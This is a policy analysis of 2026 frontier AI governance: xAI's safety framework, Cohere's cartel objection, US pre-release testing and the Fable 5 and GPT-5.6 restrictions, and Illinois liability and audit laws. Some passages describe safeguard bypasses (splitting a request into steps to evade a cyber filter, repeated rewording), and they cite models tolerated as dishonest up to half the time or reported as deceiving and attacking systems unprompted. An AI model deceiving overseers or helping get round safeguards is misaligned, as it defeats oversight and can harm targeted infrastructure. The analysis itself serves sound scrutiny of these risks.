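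The letter opposes a ban on open weights but does not discuss licences, so it does not strictly contradict the blueprint. But one of the main duties in the blueprint was to know "one's cloud, one's customers, and one's content", and a developer cannot know its customers when strangers run the model on their own machines. A regulator could still license the publication of weights, for example by requiring the retraining test first. Microsoft would have to say whether it considers that a premature restriction. Its commercial interests also differ from Anthropic's, because Microsoft can rent computing power to customers whichever model they choose.

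### Musk's warnings and xAI's record

Elon Musk has called for oversight of AI for longer than most of his competitors. In 2017 he told US state governors that they should regulate it before something went wrong. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and that September he said the industry needed a referee. He supported California's SB 1047 in 2024. *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) notes that Musk joined Altman and Amodei in calling for "pacing" in September 2026, while Zuckerberg did not.

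Musk's own company, xAI, has been slower to accept such checks. He incorporated it in the same month that he signed the letter asking for a pause. At Seoul, xAI promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It produced a draft that covered only future models and said a revised version would follow within three months, but did not publish one until August. It released Grok 4 in July without a system card, which it published about six weeks later.

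xAI's framework of August 2025 sets numerical limits, which makes it easier to check than many others, but the limits are generous. xAI would accept a model that answered fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests in its tests. If an attacker could reword a request 20 times, with a 5% chance of success each time, the chance of getting at least one answer would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the limit would not stop a patient attacker.

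To assess the risk of losing control of a model, xAI used a test called MASK, which checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. xAI set its own passing limit, which allowed a model to be dishonest up to half the time. Grok 4 passed with a rate of 43%. A referee of the kind Musk asked for would probably have questioned that limit.

xAI's record on everyday harms is worse. In January 2026 authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. The company restricted the feature only after the images had spread widely. A test for biological weapons would not have prevented this, but an ordinary check of what users could do with an image editor might have.

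xAI has also resisted disclosure. It signed only the safety chapter of the European code, and in December 2025 it sued to overturn a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company may have good legal arguments about trade secrets. Even so, Musk's support for oversight in general has not led xAI to accept more of it than its rivals, and on system cards it accepted less.

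### Cohere's objection

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to the people who want to write them. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September 2026, he calls the leading American developers a "cartel". They had asked governments to relax competition law so that they could agree on safety standards and on how fast to develop AI. Gomez thinks they are using fear to gain control over everyone else. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) likewise calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

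Gomez gives two historical examples. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three firms whose credit ratings would count under its rules, but did not publish criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In Europe, carmakers won an exemption from competition law in 1985 by arguing that cars were so complex and dangerous that manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them.

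The credit-rating example is a good warning about evaluators, though the history is slightly more complicated than Gomez suggests. The commission recognised several other firms in the 1980s and 1990s, but mergers brought the number back to three. The example is a weaker warning about who writes the rules, since the rating firms were not rating themselves. The carmakers' example is closer to what Gomez fears, because they used a safety argument to gain power over smaller businesses.

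However, competitors can agree on standards without forming a cartel. *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, a newsletter article on competition law (The Monopoly Problem, 2026), points out that private organisations already set safety standards for buildings, electrical products and much else. A shared method for testing whether a model can help make a virus would be similar. An agreement about how quickly each company may release better models is more dangerous for competition, because it limits what customers can buy. Gomez's charge is much stronger against agreements on release speed, and a public authority should approve and supervise any such deal.

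Cohere, a Canadian company, stands to gain customers if governments come to distrust American suppliers. It sells AI systems to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries, and in June Gomez warned that renting AI from foreign providers was a national security risk (Nolan, 2026, *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*).

Anthropic's proposed law would currently cover only five companies, and Cohere is not one of them. But standards can affect a company that no law covers. If a bank required every supplier to hold a certificate that the largest developers had designed, Cohere would have to get the certificate or lose the sale. Smaller developers would be much better protected if the standards body published its criteria, gave smaller companies and independent researchers a vote, and let applicants appeal to a public authority.

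## The federal programme for testing models before release

Developers disagree about what a federal tester should be able to do, but the US government already tests many of their models before release, by agreement with the companies. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to set up a second, more secretive process for models that are good at hacking. By the end of that month, the government had restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

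### What the testers receive

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first testing agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI.)

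Under these agreements, CAISI can examine models before and after release. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because when safeguards stop a model from writing an attack, testers learn little about whether it could write one. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can be done on classified systems. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

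Outsiders can't learn much from that number. NIST says the agreements encourage "voluntary product improvements", but its announcement does not identify the models, the problems found or the changes the companies made. CAISI has published criticism of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but the public learned of its high opinion of Claude Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic, and developers have more reason to share good results than bad ones.

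### The June order

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden-era requirement that developers give the government their safety test results (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Anthropic's Mythos helped change the administration's position. It partly inspired an earlier draft of the June order (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*).

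The White House had seemed ready to sign that draft in late May and had invited leading AI executives to the signing, but abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June. The draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The signed version allows 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

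The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a review in four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, create a classified benchmark for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. They also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
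3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The government and the developer together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The order's 30 days end on the date when the developer plans to give the model to its trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners then have the model to themselves. If officials took 30 days and the partners had another 30, the public would wait 60 days.

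The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements, which extend to national security risks in general.

The NSA is a natural choice to judge hacking ability because it has the experts, the secure computers and secret knowledge of how real attacks work. But it also spies on foreign governments, partly by exploiting the kind of software flaws these models find, so it has its own interest in what happens to those flaws. The order partly addresses this by setting up a clearinghouse, run with the industry, to check newly found flaws and distribute fixes.

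The order gives CAISI, which had done all those evaluations, no role of its own. The three lead agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, and BGR notes that the May draft lacked even that requirement.

OpenAI accepted the order but wanted to change who did the testing. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the order "gets the balance right" and that Chris Lehane planned to press Trump to give the evaluations to CAISI, in line with the company's blueprint. Lehane also wanted to know when a model would reach the threshold. A company can't plan a launch if it doesn't know whether its model will need a review.

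### How voluntary is it?

Under the order, developers choose whether to take part, and nothing in the section on testing authorises a compulsory licence or advance permission. This restriction on licensing and permission applies only to that section, and the order leaves every department's existing legal powers intact. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not rely on it to challenge a designation or a review that ran past 30 days.

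The Commerce Department used one of its existing powers ten days later. Some accounts say the government shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which is not quite accurate. Anthropic had released Fable to the public with strong safeguards. It had given Mythos, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter on 12 June ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Americans lost access too, but only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality.

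The administration feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It later tested eight other models on the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report and says all eight, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce it. If so, barring foreigners from Fable did little to keep that ability from them.

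The government had one good reason to act quickly. On the first day, nobody can be sure that a bypass that unlocks a harmless task won't unlock a dangerous one after a few more attempts. That could justify a suspension of a few days with written reasons. It is harder to see why Fable had to stay offline for more than two weeks if other available models could do the same thing.

The government had also helped to test Fable. Anthropic says that US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms spent thousands of hours between them attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The bypass that Amazon's researchers found was much narrower.

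A longer test might have caught this bypass, but it would have missed others if Anthropic is right to doubt that anyone can make a model's safeguards perfect. The government therefore also needs rules for weaknesses found after release, covering how serious a weakness must be to justify a recall, who decides, and how soon the company sees the evidence. Anthropic argued that if any narrow bypass were grounds for a recall, no frontier developer could release anything.

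On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The visible change was the new filter, which also blocks harmless coding requests more often than the old one did.

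Anthropic also promised the government that it would give designated agencies earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, lend them staff and computing power for testing, and tell officials promptly about serious bypasses. These commitments are useful, although Anthropic made them after losing its best products for more than two weeks. Bove, citing Politico, adds that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, which suggests that officials asked before they gave orders.

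### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI appeared to have learned from its rival's experience. In late June, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science policy asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

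Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to start with 20 partners. OpenAI described the approval of customers in mild terms, telling Roytburg and Nolan that it shared names and the government gave feedback.

The most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was below the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. It had found flaws in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers but had not, on its own, turned them into a complete attack. OpenAI agreed to the limited launch as a short-term step but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not want this kind of access process to become the "long-term default". It argued that the restrictions kept the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others.

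The White House cleared the model after technical tests and talks with the company, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). It became publicly available on 9 July (Quartz, 2026), 13 days after the limited launch.

A 13-day delay is modest, and well within what several developers have offered to accept. Critics objected more to how the government obtained it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's use of existing powers "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who had praised OpenAI's plan for civilian testing, complained that the system was informal, with no consistent rules and no firm limits on the state.

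Both have a strong case. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but two weeks earlier the same administration had taken Anthropic's newest models off the market, so the request was hard to treat as optional. For those 13 days a customer needed official clearance to use GPT-5.6, although Trump's order, signed that month, stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Officials published no criteria for clearance, and customers they rejected could not appeal.

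### The framework of August 2026

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary process, and on 3 August a White House official said they had finished. The official gave no details of the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would begin using it.

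The next day, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to review it. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, the Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among them. Those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, so the work may not have been finished. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary led the work jointly.

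Attending a meeting does not commit a company to anything, and the White House released no list of the companies that had joined. The companies' own statements are a better guide. Anthropic's June promises are the most detailed. OpenAI had said it would help design a "repeatable process" for future releases, and in August it committed to letting government agencies test GPT-6 Astra. Microsoft and xAI had agreements with CAISI, though 高 does not name xAI among those at the meeting. Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already proposed a preview of up to 30 days, while Meta's Zuckerberg soon opposed any fixed review period.

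Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests measure how well a model can attack computer systems, and that the government invites developers to take part but does not require it. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University doubts that developers can easily decline. She told 高 that once the White House decides a model is a security risk, the company has no room to refuse.

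*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that models with downloadable weights are exempt, and that White House advisers told the companies the exemption would hold for now.

The exemption for open models is hard to defend on security grounds. Most open models are weaker than the best closed ones, so they would fall below the NSA's threshold anyway. The exemption makes a difference only for open models that are good enough at hacking to reach the threshold. Those models most need testing before release, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. The government may have wanted to spare small developers and researchers the paperwork, but a threshold based on capability would already do that.

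The White House still had not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) observed that trusted partner status still had no established criteria.

### Britain's place in the queue

The White House has also asked that US agencies test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute does. The institute had tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch in June, but Anthropic later declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. That decision is consistent with the White House's request, but Anthropic may have had its own reasons for limiting access.

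It is reasonable for the US government to want to know before anyone else what an American model could do to American power stations, but the effect of letting it test first depends on the timetable. If US agencies use their full 30 days and the developer releases the model the next day, the British testers get no access before the public does. The June order may already lead to this, since it puts the government's 30 days before access for "other trusted partners", and officials could count the institute as one of those.

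Losing the institute's tests would matter because it publishes some of its findings. 高 notes that shortly before the August meeting, the institute reported that leading models had shown unprecedented deception and had attacked systems without being told to. A second team also finds things the first one misses, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable. The United States already shares some of its most sensitive intelligence with Britain, so it is hard to argue that it can't trust British officials with a language model. The two countries could test at the same time and compare results without delaying anyone.

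### Who the testers answer to

In the autumn CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. An executive order had required the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. In early October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, which might provide the clear leader that was lacking in August.

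The Associated Press reported in November, citing its sources, that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices, although the centre is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. The story, which PBS News carried as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), noted concerns about the centre's independence.

A president is entitled to know what his agencies have found, and some coordination would be welcome after the confusion of the summer. But informal reporting may leave no record of who asked for what. Suppose the testers find the same weakness in two models, one from a company that the White House likes and one from a company it is fighting. If the White House responded to the first finding with a friendly phone call and to the second with an export order, outsiders couldn't tell whether the difference was due to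 the models or to politics. Anthropic would have particular reason to wonder, since it has already fought the government in court over military uses of Claude.

The arrangement also weakens the case for giving CAISI more power, since supporters such as Ball favoured it partly because it is a civilian agency. Congress could protect the centre's independence by requiring testers to send their written findings to the developer and the White House at the same time, and by barring anyone outside the centre from altering them.

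### How much has to stay secret?

The government has sound reasons for some secrecy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. Publishing a benchmark could undermine the first two aims, because its tasks might show attackers which methods work. Developers could also train their models on the tasks, or train them to score just below the threshold. The order requires officials to protect the design of unreleased models, and companies will be slow to hand these models over without that protection.

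These reasons for secrecy apply to the test questions, the threshold and the details of each model, but not to the rest of the process. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review may last, how a developer can dispute a designation, or which official makes the final decision. The government could also publish each year how many models it reviewed, the average delay, and how many developers changed something as a result.

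Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Those developers are exempt for now, but a start-up planning its first powerful closed model would have to guess at rules that OpenAI and Google have read. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, also notes that the process could influence how companies develop AI while many of its details stay confidential.

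Congress has had barely more success than the public in getting answers. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what criteria it used to assess models and what justified the restrictions on Anthropic.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes two changes, both of which would leave the benchmark classified. The NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. To address this, the first change would have the Defense Department appoint research centres that already work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, to assess the evaluations. These centres have the secure buildings and the staff, and they take no money from AI developers. Officials would still make the final decision.

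This would help with technical errors, such as a benchmark that a model could pass by remembering published answers. It would help less with political pressure, because the centres depend on government contracts and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. Their assessments would be more valuable if they also went to the congressional intelligence committees, whose members can read classified material and do not work for the president. The extra step would also take time, so it should fit within the 30 days.

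The second proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable for both security and business. The June order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get help with cyber defence. Without public criteria, a small electricity company can't tell whether it qualifies, and nobody can check whether access went to the organisations most at risk or to those that lobbied most effectively.

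## Illinois on liability for catastrophes and compulsory audits

In the first half of 2026, Illinois lawmakers considered one bill that would have excused AI developers from liability for many catastrophes their models helped cause, and another that required them to hire outside auditors. OpenAI supported the first bill in April and a version of the second in May. The audit bill became law in July.

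### The shield in SB 3444

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), on 4 February. It covered developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP or more than $100 million of computing to train. Such a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before the release, and had published a transparency report when the model came out.

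A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model had caused or materially enabled in one of two ways. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something, with "no meaningful human intervention", that would be a crime if a person did it. Press reports tended not to make these conditions clear. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) listed deaths, property damage and weapons as if any one would be enough.

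The conditions were easy to meet. The protocol needed only a high-level summary of the company's tests, risk thresholds and defences. It had to state "whether and how" the company used outside testers, so a company could say it used none. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models, whatever the agency found. The bill treated compliance with a similar law in another state as compliance with its own terms, so developers might have qualified for the liability shield with documents that California already required them to publish.

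OpenAI's spokesperson, Jamie Radice, said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for OpenAI, warned against a patchwork of inconsistent state rules and asked for a federal framework. (The shield would have lapsed if Congress passed overlapping rules.)

Anthropic opposed the bill and took the same position on safe harbours in its June framework for Congress. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Munis (2026) reports that Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, because a developer would still have been liable for smaller harms and for reckless conduct.

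### OpenAI changes sides

Anthropic supported SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and hire an auditor every year. It would also have required chatbot companies to plan for risks to children and report incidents, and would have let the attorney general seek fines. Munis reported that the bill would make developers liable when a chatbot harmed a child, but the text did not create a right to compensation for such harm.

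In mid-May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the safe harbour in SB 3444. In written testimony reported in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Niedermeyer said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety and a path towards national standards. She wrote that the company had been "silent" on the safe harbour and that some people had taken this as an endorsement.

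This is hard to accept, because SB 3444 contained little apart from the liability shield. It did not require developers to publish anything. The protocol and the report were only conditions for protection, and a company that ignored them would have remained open to lawsuits. Transformer also notes that the bill's sponsor described it as "an initiative of OpenAI".

OpenAI's new position was still a real change. It and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, a later version of SB 3261. Transformer thought this was the first time OpenAI had backed outside audits in a state bill. New York's legislature had included audits in the original version of its RAISE Act but removed them after the industry objected.

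The Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May after four floor amendments, and the legislature adopted it on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). Senators repeatedly extended the committee deadline for SB 3444, then sent the bill back on 22 May to the committee that assigns bills. The Illinois General Assembly's official history, *SB3444* (2026), records no vote on it.

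A trade group for other AI companies opposed SB 315, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July. He said Illinois wanted "innovation with security" and criticised the federal government's lack of leadership, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*.

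### What lawmakers changed

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is stricter than SB 3261 in some ways and weaker in others.

| Subject | SB 3261 as introduced | SB 315 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Large chatbot providers need a plan | Not covered |
| Very dangerous models | No use or release if the catastrophic risk is unreasonable | No such ban |
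| Audit report | Attorney general may read all of it | Public and state receive a redacted copy |
| Theft of model weights | Company must always report it | Company must report it if it leads to death or injury |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The most important loss was SB 3261's ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model or using one internally. The ban would have let the attorney general act against a company that did so even while following its own plan. SB 315 sets no standard for how much risk is too much.

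The narrower rule on stolen weights is also a mistake. A thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards and keep it for months before using it. The state would want to know about the theft during those months, before anyone is hurt.

### What SB 315 requires

The main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The compute threshold is the same as California's, so it misses the same efficient but powerful models.

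From 1 January 2027, a large developer must:

- file a yearly statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency that names its main owners, and pay a share of the cost of running the law;
- publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk;
- send the agency summaries of any assessments of the risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months;
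- report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

It must also give employees who work on these risks a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company, with monthly updates on what the company has done. California's protections are weaker and New York's law has none, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

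From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. Neither California nor New York requires an audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives people about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The first auditors will have little history to examine, because the framework and audit requirements start on the same day.

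No state body licenses or chooses the auditors. A firm qualifies if it is competent to do the audit and has experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the firm nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

These rules stop a company from paying extra for a good report, but they do not stop it from choosing an evaluator it expects to be lenient. Before 2028, Illinois could add the ratings and random assignment that Anthropic suggested.

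The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. This is much better than the fixed set of documents Google proposed, since it could include internal logs. The company may insist that auditors read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies. The law also requires the auditor to assess the company's internal controls, but it does not mention interviews with staff, and an auditor would find it hard to make that assessment without them.

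The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit is still mostly procedural, so a company with a weak framework could pass it.

A company that breaks its framework, skips an audit or fails to report an incident can be fined, but only the attorney general can bring the case. The maximum fine for a first violation equals 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company the main duties cover. A critical audit report would probably worry most developers more than the fine, because customers and plaintiffs' lawyers could read it.

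### Who would pay for a $2 billion attack?

SB 315 leaves most questions of compensation to ordinary negligence law. A person who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm the law compensates. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. If *B* is less than *P* × *L*, a reasonable company would normally have taken the precaution. This comparison is a guide and does not require juries to have exact numbers. When a criminal did the immediate damage, the court also asks whether the crime was foreseeable.

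Suppose a gang uses a frontier model to break into several power companies and wreck $2 billion of equipment. Before the release, the developer's testers had found that users could get around the model's cyber filter by splitting a request into small steps. A fix would have cost $5 million, including the delay. Managers thought the flaw was minor and released the model, as their published framework allowed. If they should have foreseen a 1% chance of such an attack, the expected loss was $20 million, four times the cost of the fix.

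Under common law, the power companies would have a reasonable case. The developer could reply that they had neglected their own security, or that the gang could have done the same with another model. That second reply, which Anthropic also made about Claude Fable 5, might succeed. If the power companies won, the developer might owe them anything up to $2 billion, depending on how the court divided the blame. (Businesses that lost only income during the blackout would usually have a much weaker claim than the owners of the damaged equipment.)

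SB 3444 might have changed nothing, even though the damage was twice its threshold. No weapon of mass destruction was involved, and if the gang chose the targets and directed each step, there was meaningful human intervention, so the shield would seem not to apply. The developer's lawyers could still try to use a clause about aiding and abetting, by arguing that the model had helped with the crime and that no human had intervened in its answers.

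If the gang instead typed a single instruction and the model spent two days choosing targets and breaking into them by itself, the developer would have a good argument that the shield applied. The power companies would then have to prove recklessness, and the testers' warning might be enough. But if the developer had carelessly never run that test, there would be no warning to show the court, and the power companies might get nothing. The shield could therefore have discouraged developers from looking for problems when their own protocols did not require it.

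The Illinois bill would also have protected a developer more when its model acted alone than when a criminal directed it. California lawmakers took the opposite approach in a 2025 bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI had caused the harm autonomously.

SB 315 leaves existing remedies intact, so the power companies could still sue for negligence. They could not sue under the new law itself, as Legal Examiner's *Illinois New AI Law Starts January 2027* points out. The state could not fine the developer for breaking its framework, because the developer had followed it.

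If the gang directed the attack, the developer might not have to report it, because SB 315's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If the model acted alone, the developer would have 72 hours to report the attack. If it failed to do so, it could be fined up to $1 million, or one two-thousandth of the damage.

The audit report could help either side in court, though a favorable one should not count for much if the developer's rules were easy to meet. The developer must keep an unredacted copy while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards, so the power companies' lawyers could ask a judge for it.

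### Is any shield worth having?

One argument for protecting developers is that they make a general-purpose tool and cannot control everything people do with it. From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability* quotes an example that the AI researcher Andrew Ng used against California's SB 1047. The same electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers pay for every harmful use, he argued, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful.

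This is a good argument against making developers pay for all misuse, but negligence law does not do that. A motor manufacturer that took reasonable care would not have to pay for the bomb. A developer that runs its own model also has more control than a motor manufacturer, because it can watch for suspicious requests and cut off a customer.

Uncertainty is a better reason to consider a liability shield. A jury would decide what counted as reasonable care after a disaster, when the danger would look obvious in hindsight. One verdict could bankrupt a company that had tried hard to be careful. A shield could reduce this uncertainty and reward companies for meeting a demanding standard.

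But somebody other than the developer would have to set that standard and check that the developer met it. California's SB 813, another 2025 bill, came closer to this. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), it would have given civil immunity for harms from AI certified by a private body that the attorney general had designated. Developers might still have looked for the most lenient certifier, but SB 3444 would not have required them to use one.

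Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that SB 3444 was "pretty indefensible". He objected that developers would get nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in return for very weak requirements. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that intent or recklessness was an unusual test for companies doing highly dangerous things, since their liability typically doesn't depend on their state of mind. She was describing strict liability, under which a company that uses explosives, for example, may have to pay for harm even if it was careful. Courts have not settled whether strict liability applies to developing frontier AI. If it does, SB 3444 would have lowered the standard from strict liability, past negligence, to intent or recklessness.

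The thresholds would also have made the incentive to take care weakest for the largest disasters, when it matters most. If a model acting alone seriously injured 99 people because of its developer's carelessness, all 99 could sue, but if it injured 100, none could recover anything without proving recklessness.

If lawmakers think unlimited liability would drive useful companies out of business, they can cap it without leaving victims unpaid. US law limits what nuclear plant owners must pay after an accident, but it requires them to buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund. SB 3444 had neither requirement, so victims would have borne the loss.

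OpenAI's worry about a patchwork of state laws is a reason to make disclosure rules similar across states, but it doesn't support a liability shield. A special liability rule in Illinois would have added another difference between states, since victims whose claims came under another state's law could still have sued for negligence.

### The cases against OpenAI

Courts will probably rule on smaller harms first. In May, Transformer reported that the family of a school shooting victim was suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had told the attacker how to use a gun and when to strike to cause the most casualties.

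Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, and eight other state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits.

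SB 3444 would probably not have blocked any of these claims, because they concern harm to individuals or small groups. SB 315 does not cover them either, since its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

A state that accuses a company of misleading the public can focus on what the company knew and what it told its customers. But a family suing for negligence has to show that ChatGPT's answers contributed to a death, even though the victim or another person took the final step. OpenAI's records of the conversations could be decisive, because they would show what the user asked and whether the safeguards responded.

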